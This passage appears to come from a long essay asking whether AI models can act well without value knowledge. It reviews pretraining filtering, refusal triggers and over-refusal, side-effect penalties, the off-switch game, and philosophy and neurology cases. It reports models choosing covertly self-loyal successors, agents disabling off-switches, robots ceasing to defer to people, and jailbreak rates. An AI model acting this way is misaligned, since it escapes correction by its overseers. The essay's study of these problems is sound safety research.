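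The benefit had limits. When more than 10 percent of the training text was toxic, steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. With strong steering, optimized jailbreaks succeeded against the toxic-trained model 38.5 percent of the time and against the clean model 46 percent of the time, a difference of 15 requests out of 200. Toxicity is also much narrower than harm, since a model can give harmful instructions, such as a guide to embezzlement, in polite language.

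### Why biology is different

Filtering out dangerous science does not backfire, which suggests that removing harmful text does not consistently make models behave worse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents that contained terms related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped about 8 percent of pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

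O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed from their training data. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

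They suggest that facts and propensities respond differently to filtering, which would reconcile this with the studies of toxic and harmful text. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn it. A propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. A model that knows no biology can still agree to help with a bioweapon, although it will be bad at it.

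They offer this as speculation, but their tests fit it. When they attacked several of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Value knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either of their two categories. It is knowledge, but it is spread across many documents, and little of it is as precise as a laboratory protocol. The success of filtering biology is therefore a poor guide to how well filtering ethics would work.

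One experiment on the filtered models resembles a restoration test. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a passage containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models did well with these passages, so lacking the facts had not damaged their ability to use them. If the same held for ethics, a model that had never learned what people consider harmful might still act on an accurate note about harm, provided it could understand the note.

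### Refusing the unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford then asked whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to decline medical questions from the public while answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model that had never seen medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the model with normal medical knowledge, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. So selective refusal did not require knowledge of the subject, and seemed easier to learn without it. This is a small, related test of the reverse direction, with medicine in place of ethics.

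Rathi and Radford think the model had learned to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't, and refused when the words were unfamiliar. As evidence, probes could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the ordinary one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Removing whole documents worked much less well, and the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Presumably, stray medical words remained in other documents and made familiar and unfamiliar words harder to separate.

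A model that had never read about crime might learn to refuse in the same way, by treating unfamiliar requests as forbidden. It would refuse anything containing the unfamiliar word "embezzle," but might help with the same crime if it were described in bland accounting language, where every word is familiar. Rathi and Radford distinguish medicine from toxicity on these grounds. A model trained on filtered text has seen most of the words in a toxic sentence, but not in that combination.

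### Leaving out stories about AI

In one case, filtering alone seems to have improved a model's behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most writing about AI, including news, safety research and science fiction about evil machines, from the training text of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The filter removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data.

They then told the pretrained models to answer as an AI assistant and gave them thousands of choices between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it either loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent,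 so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for behaving well. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run per condition, but both gaps are large.

The filtered model still had knowledge of ethics, since its training data included many novels, court reports and histories in which people lie and seize power and others condemn them for it. It lacked a set of expectations about how AI systems behave. A pretrained model that has to answer as an AI assistant predicts what such a character would do, and this model's training data contained fewer examples of AI characters behaving badly. Its improvement is therefore not evidence that a model can behave well without value knowledge.

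Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. When the researchers kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, making up about 1 percent of the total, the misaligned share fell from 45 to 9 percent. Filtering the ordinary text as well made little further difference. Many of the synthetic documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. They teach both a reason and a habit, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

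Another model was trained on documents about AI systems that behave badly. Before post-training, it did slightly worse than the ordinary model, choosing the misaligned action 51 percent of the time on the first set of questions. After both models went through the same post-training, it did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior is easier to train away when a model has already learned to represent it, the same explanation that Li, Chen and colleagues gave for toxicity.

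## Good conduct that does not rest on value knowledge

If a model kept behaving well after losing its value knowledge, something else would have to be producing the behavior. Some possible sources produce behavior that hardly counts as conduct, since a pocket calculator also never helps anyone embezzle. Others are so close to good motives that philosophers have argued about them for fifty years. They also fail in different situations, so it matters which one a model depends on.

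### Inability

A system that cannot produce a harm does not need to recognize it in order to avoid it. For example, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without data on dangerous biology cannot help with it, even if they are willing to.

A lost skill can look like good judgment. Suppose a model has lost its knowledge of chemistry but can still write verse. It can help with birthday poems but not with nerve gas, so its help goes mostly to harmless requests. The model doesn't have to represent harm for this to happen, because the developers knew which subject was dangerous and removed it. Comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic distinguishes lost skill from judgment, since the model also fails to help a safety officer who asks how to store the same chemicals.

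The protection ends when someone supplies the missing knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did by putting the relevant passages into the prompt. A model that can search the web might find that knowledge itself. Most everyday wrongs also take no special skill. Embezzlers use the same bookkeeping as honest accountants, and anyone who can tell the truth can lie. Inability also prevents good conduct that takes skill. For example, a model that knows no pharmacology can't warn a user that two medicines are dangerous together.

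None of this is a motive to avoid harm. Such a motive would still influence a model's behavior if the harmful act became possible, whereas a model that had merely been incapable of the act might then do it.

### Alarming words

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model then learns to refuse in response to any wording that accompanied refusals in training, even wording unrelated to harm. They call such wording a refusal trigger. For instance, if many harmful examples began with "Give me a step-by-step guide," the phrase could become a trigger, and the model might refuse a harmless request that used it. They propose taking these triggers into account during safety training.

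A model that reacts to a keyword can score well on an easy test without judging whether requests are harmful. Suppose a model refuses exactly those requests that contain the word "embezzle." If the word appears in 80 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones, the model's refusal gap (its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its rate on harmless ones) is 0.70. If the harmful requests instead all use bland accounting language and the harmless ones all come from auditors who write "embezzle," the same model's gap is −1, the worst possible score.

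XSTest, a benchmark by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests for this weakness. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests, so refusals of the safe prompts measure over-refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it to test how starting the assistant's answer with a short opening affects refusal in a version of OLMo-3-7B with no chat training. The researchers score refusal and harmfulness separately, because a model that doesn't refuse has not necessarily complied.

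Over-refusal rates vary widely. In Azizi and colleagues' experiments, the complete Qwen3-1.7B refused about 5 percent of harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B, before any unlearning, refused about half of the prompts that Mushtaq and colleagues classed as benign. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of prompts, so a single over-refusal rate is hard to interpret.

A trigger should not be called motivation, because it responds to the wording of a request regardless of what is at stake. A model can refuse a request that it labels harmless, as Zhao and colleagues found when they added a refusal direction to a request for a cake recipe. If a model's refusals survived the removal of its value knowledge, triggers would be the least interesting explanation and probably the most likely.

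### General caution

An agent can avoid many harms without knowing which outcomes are harmful by limiting how much it changes its environment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a method called attainable utility preservation, in which the agent pursues its task but receives a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue other goals, which can be random. The idea is that damage to the world tends to interfere with many goals at once, including the ones people care about.

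For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in situation s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. (Later rewards count slightly less.) The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes over all the extra goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes its ordinary task reward R minus a scaled version of the penalty:

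R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the extra goals if it does nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three extra goals, each with a Q-value of 10 if the agent does nothing. A shortcut through a vase would change these values to 4, 10 and 9, for a penalty of 7. With λ at 0.67, the scaled penalty is 0.67 × 7/30, or about 0.16. If the shortcut adds only 0.1 in task reward, the agent walks around the vase without having been told that vases matter.

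Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its own off-switch, put a vase it had just rescued back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. They drew the extra goals, normally 30, at random. They also tested versions of the method that each changed one design choice.

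| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Measures the change one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Penalizes only lost ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compares with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Compares with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

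The off-switch world shows why the formula counts gains as well as losses. If the agent does nothing there, it is shut down and can't pursue any goal. Disabling the switch therefore increases its abilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling it.

The size of the penalty also depends on when the comparison is made. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. The full method avoids this underestimate by forecasting nine steps of inaction after each choice.

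The strangest failure occurred in the vase world, where the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off the belt before it was destroyed. One version of the agent was penalized for differences from a world in which it had never acted. The vase would have been destroyed in that world, so the penalty continued as long as the vase was intact. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

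As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the ability to reach one goal correlates with the ability to reach others. But too much caution stops the agent from completing its task. Finishing the task ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any extra goal, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

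The larger problem is that the penalty depends on the agent's power rather than on anyone's welfare. A cruel remark or a small fraud may leave the agent's options almost unchanged, while curing a disease could change them greatly. The method never penalizes doing nothing, so it gives the agent no reason to warn anyone. Leaving the pallet alone was right because the delivery was part of work already under way. If the pallet had been about to crush the person, the penalty for stopping it could have been just as large.

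*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by replacing the Q-values with other kinds of scores and adjusting λ while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is better than guessing λ, but somebody still has to determine which outcomes are undesirable, so the method depends on value knowledge from outside the system.

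The penalty affects the agent's choices, since the agent gives up task reward to avoid side effects. This makes the penalty more like a motive than inability or a trigger is. It still isn't value motivation, because the agent doesn't recognize anything as harmful.

### Leaving the decision to a person

A machine can also do what people want by letting them decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze a robot that is built to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

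Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20), or −5 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 on average, which makes deferring to the person the robot's best option.

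More generally, let U be the value of the action to the person. For a person who always chooses correctly, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is what the robot gains, compared with switching itself off, when the person allows good actions. The second is the loss it avoids, compared with acting at once, when the person stops bad ones. Here they are 5 and 10, so Δ is 5. As long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly best.

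The person knows what is good for them, and the robot gets that knowledge from their decision to allow or stop the action, much as an altered model would get it from the notes in a restoration test. The robot needs very little value knowledge of its own, but it has to treat the person's choice as evidence. If it regarded the off-switch as a random hazard, waiting for the person's decision would never be better than its best alternative.

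The best-known objection is that the robot defers less as it learns. In the table below, the two possible values stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes. If the person's error rate is higher than the figure in the last column, the robot does better not to defer.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate that ends deference |
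|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that stopped deferring would switch itself off at 50 percent confidence, but at 99 percent it would bypass even a person who makes the wrong choice only one time in forty. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds the same trend over repeated orders. A robot that keeps learning a person's preferences obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

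The robot defers less as it becomes more confident about what people value, whether or not that confidence is justified. Little is lost if it has learned correctly. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in the robot's model of what people might value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer a system whose obedience depends on less, such as one small module that programmers have verified. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats another worry from the original analysis, that a robot with some other way to learn what people want may do better to disable the switch, learn what they want, and then decide.

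Deliberately keeping the robot uncertain is an obvious remedy, but it makes the robot less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Some uncertainty is still essential, because *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without any will disable its off switch if people are less than fully rational.

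The robot's reason to defer weakens as it learns what people want, which also limits what the off-switch game can show about good conduct without value knowledge. Once the robot has learned enough to stop deferring, its conduct depends on its own value knowledge.

Another limitation is that the robot serves whoever holds the switch. If that person is an embezzler, theft may be the action that serves them best. A model that defers to its users therefore needs some other safeguard to protect everyone else. Choosing whom it should defer to also takes value knowledge, even if only the developers have it.

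Still, deference has a better claim to be called motivation than anything discussed so far. On the Humean theory, this robot has the desire and gets the belief from the person. Its aim is the person's good, whatever that turns out to be, much like the general desire to do right that Michael Smith called a fetish. In a chat model, this would be hard to tell apart from plain obedience. One check would be whether the model defers less to someone it has reason to think is confused, as the off-switch robot does with poor judges.

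### Huckleberry Finn

People can also act well from a warmer motive than caution or obedience. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, which Huck and everyone he knows regard as stealing. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds that he can't do it. He tells them the man on his raft is white, and afterward thinks he has been weak and wicked.

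Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes a conflict between Huck's sympathy for Jim, who is escaping slavery, and a conscience shaped by a bad morality. All the arguments Huck considers favor turning Jim in. He reminds himself that Jim's owner never harmed him, and that Jim even plans to steal his own children out of slavery. Huck has only his feelings to set against these arguments, as when Jim calls him a true friend and he feels sick. On this account, Huck does right without acting for a moral reason. Bennett doesn't think sympathy is always a good guide, since a mother who can't bear her sick child's screams may keep the child from a doctor.

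Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks this gives Huck too little credit. During their time on the raft, Huck comes to see Jim as a person like himself, and he even apologizes to Jim, which his society would find unthinkable. Handing Jim over is wrong because he is a person, and Huck is reluctant for the same reason. Huck therefore acts for the right reason, though he doesn't know that it is right.

To support this, Arpaly describes a man named Ron who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron does what is right but deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong. So wanting to do right isn't enough for an act to deserve praise and, if Arpaly is correct about Huck, isn't necessary either.

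Bennett and Arpaly agree about what Huck does and that he feels for Jim, but they disagree about what the feeling responds to. Arpaly concedes that Huck would deserve no praise if he were moved by something like the human fondness for animals with big eyes. One could test what moves a real person by changing the circumstances. Someone who responds to personhood should also protect a runaway he finds annoying, whereas someone who is only squeamish might betray a friend as long as he didn't have to watch. A researcher does much the same thing when rewording a request to see whether a model's refusals depend on harm or on a particular word.

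Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, calls the condition that Arpaly describes moral blindsight. In ordinary blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess where objects are. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King argues that people cannot act well in this way, because those who have no idea what kind of act they are performing perform it only by accident. Holton replies that cyclists first steer briefly in the opposite direction when they turn, and most have no idea that they do it. Their steering is not accidental, because they learned it and do it reliably.

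Holton nevertheless doubts that Huck has moral blindsight. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. The line suggests that Huck is confused but has some sense of the moral case for helping Jim. Holton also thinks moral blindsight would be surprising in someone who could reflect on his friendship and notice that it seemed good. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* offers a middle position, in which Huck appreciates the moral reason through a feeling, without believing that it is a moral reason.

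Holton's doubt applies less strongly to a language model. A researcher can interfere directly with a model's explicit judgments, and the model may be unable to infer the missing judgment from its behavior. Moral blindsight might therefore be easier to produce in a model than to find in a person.

But Huck is not an example of good conduct without value knowledge. He knows what the people around him consider wrong, and he knows that Jim is a friend who loves his children and longs to be free. He lacks a correct verdict, as does a model that Ripa and Davies have edited to call cheating creative. His case shows that good conduct may survive the removal of a verdict, and that it can still reflect a good motive when it does. But his goodness is fragile, because it came from months of living beside one man, and he might have felt nothing for a stranger.

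### Moral emotions without moral judgment

Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, extends the idea to creatures that may never make moral judgments. In the example, an elephant named Grace helps up Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family, after she collapses. Grace tries to get Eleanor to walk and stays beside her for an hour after she falls again. Rowlands claims only that compassion could have moved Grace, and that compassion would be a moral motive.

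Philosophers usually divide the moral world into patients, whose interests count, and agents, who are responsible for what they do. Rowlands adds moral subjects, who are sometimes moved by moral considerations but may not be responsible for their actions. On this account, an emotion has moral content if it is appropriate only when some moral claim is true. Indignation at an insult, for example, is appropriate only if the insult was wrong. A creature can feel such an emotion without being able to think the moral claim.

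Immanuel Kant and Aristotle would object that Grace's feelings control her, because she can't step back and ask whether she ought to act on them. Rowlands answers with a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin is distressed by suffering and delighted by happiness, and acts accordingly, but he can't examine his motives. Rowlands then supposes that these feelings come from a "moral module" in Myshkin's mind, which works on good reasons that he can't inspect and is right as often as an ideal judge would be. Rowlands thinks it would then be unreasonable to deny that Myshkin is a moral subject.

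Reflection does not guarantee the control that the objection demands either. If feelings can control Myshkin, circumstances that a more reflective person barely notices can also control that person's judgments about feelings. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, answers the objection differently, arguing that animals do have the necessary control because they can unconsciously select among their motives.

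Rowlands makes a good case that moral motivation doesn't require reflection, but his example of Myshkin doesn't show whether it requires value knowledge. Myshkin's module distinguishes right from wrong about as well as an ideal judge, so it must contain a great deal of information about both. He has value knowledge that he can't put into words. A model like Myshkin would fail every direct question about harm but still be selective about which requests it refused.

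Grace is a better test, because she presumably has no hidden moral expert inside her. She may have only a sensitivity to distress and an urge to relieve it. This would lead her to help when she saw or heard someone in distress, so it would work well for harms that hurt someone nearby. It would fail for embezzlement, where the victims are out of sight and may not know for years. It could also fail when helping someone causes them distress, as with the child at the doctor's. Her compassion, if that is what it is, has the best claim to be called motivation among the cases here that require so little knowledge. It would still be a poor substitute for value knowledge in an assistant that handles other people's money.

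All of this depends on what animals feel. Pierce, reviewing Rowlands's *Can Animals Be Moral?* under the same title, finds it odd that the book contains so little about animals. Pierce thinks the evidence that some species have such emotions is already strong, but the argument from Grace also requires evidence that the emotions guide behavior well in situations where a simple response to distress would go wrong.

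### Patients who lose social concepts

Brain disease comes closer to the missing experiment, because it can take away knowledge that a person once had. Frontotemporal lobar degeneration is a group of dementias that damage the front and sides of the brain. In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) tested 19 patients and 19 healthy people on social concepts. A participant might have to choose whether "courage" or "controlled" was more closely related to "adventurous". The healthy group averaged 89.8 percent and the patients 65.7 percent, where guessing would give 50. Sixteen of the patients were impaired.

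Another test asked about the consequences of social behavior. For example, ignoring an employer's requests is more likely to lead to a lower standard of living than to a violent attack. Nine patients were impaired on long-term consequences like this one. Six had lost significantly more of their social concepts than of their knowledge of long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Disease can evidently damage some parts of social knowledge separately from others. An experiment on a language model could likewise remove one part and leave another that still supports good conduct.

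The patients' conduct generally deteriorated too. Inappropriate behavior is an early symptom of these diseases. Zahn and colleagues conclude that many patients have lost the knowledge of what is appropriate, and so can't be expected to act on it. The more common explanation is that patients still know how to behave but can no longer suppress their urges. Zahn and colleagues' conclusion is what we would expect if action depends on motive, and motive on recognizing what is appropriate.

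The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Zahn and colleagues compared the test scores with one another and with the volume of particular brain regions, but not with measurements of how each patient behaved. The test also used words, and every patient who took the standard naming test was impaired on it. Some may have lost the word "courage" but still been able to recognize a brave act, much as the pruned Qwen model may have lost only the word "yes."

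*A tale of two hemispheres* looked at behavior more directly in semantic dementia, a form of the disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. It compared ten patients with mainly right-sided brain damage to twelve with mainly left-sided damage. Caregivers rated the right-sided group lower on empathic concern. Across the patients, greater social and emotional disturbance went with greater changes in behavior. Knowledge and conduct appear to fail together here, but the disease may have damaged motivation as well as knowledge, since empathic concern is closer to motivation.

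Zahn and colleagues also recount cases of the opposite kind, in which people know the consequences of their behavior but don't care. Such cases are fairly easy to find. A patient known as EVR began to behave badly after surgeons removed a tumor from the front of his brain, yet he did well on a test of the consequences of social behavior. In another study, all 16 patients with the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia could describe what their actions might lead to, but 12 were not very concerned.

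There are a few hints that people can lose social concepts and still behave well. According to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, clinics routinely see behavior change in patients whose damage is mainly in the right temporal lobe, but some well-studied patients don't fit this pattern. Zahn and colleagues classed patients as having semantic dementia only if they had gone at least two years with serious communication problems and no other clinically relevant symptoms. During those two years, the patients' understanding of words was failing, but their conduct had apparently not changed enough to count as a symptom. This doesn't show whether their social concepts had already gone. A clinician who tested those concepts in the early years, and asked the family how the patient was behaving, might find the human counterpart of a model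 that behaves well without value knowledge.
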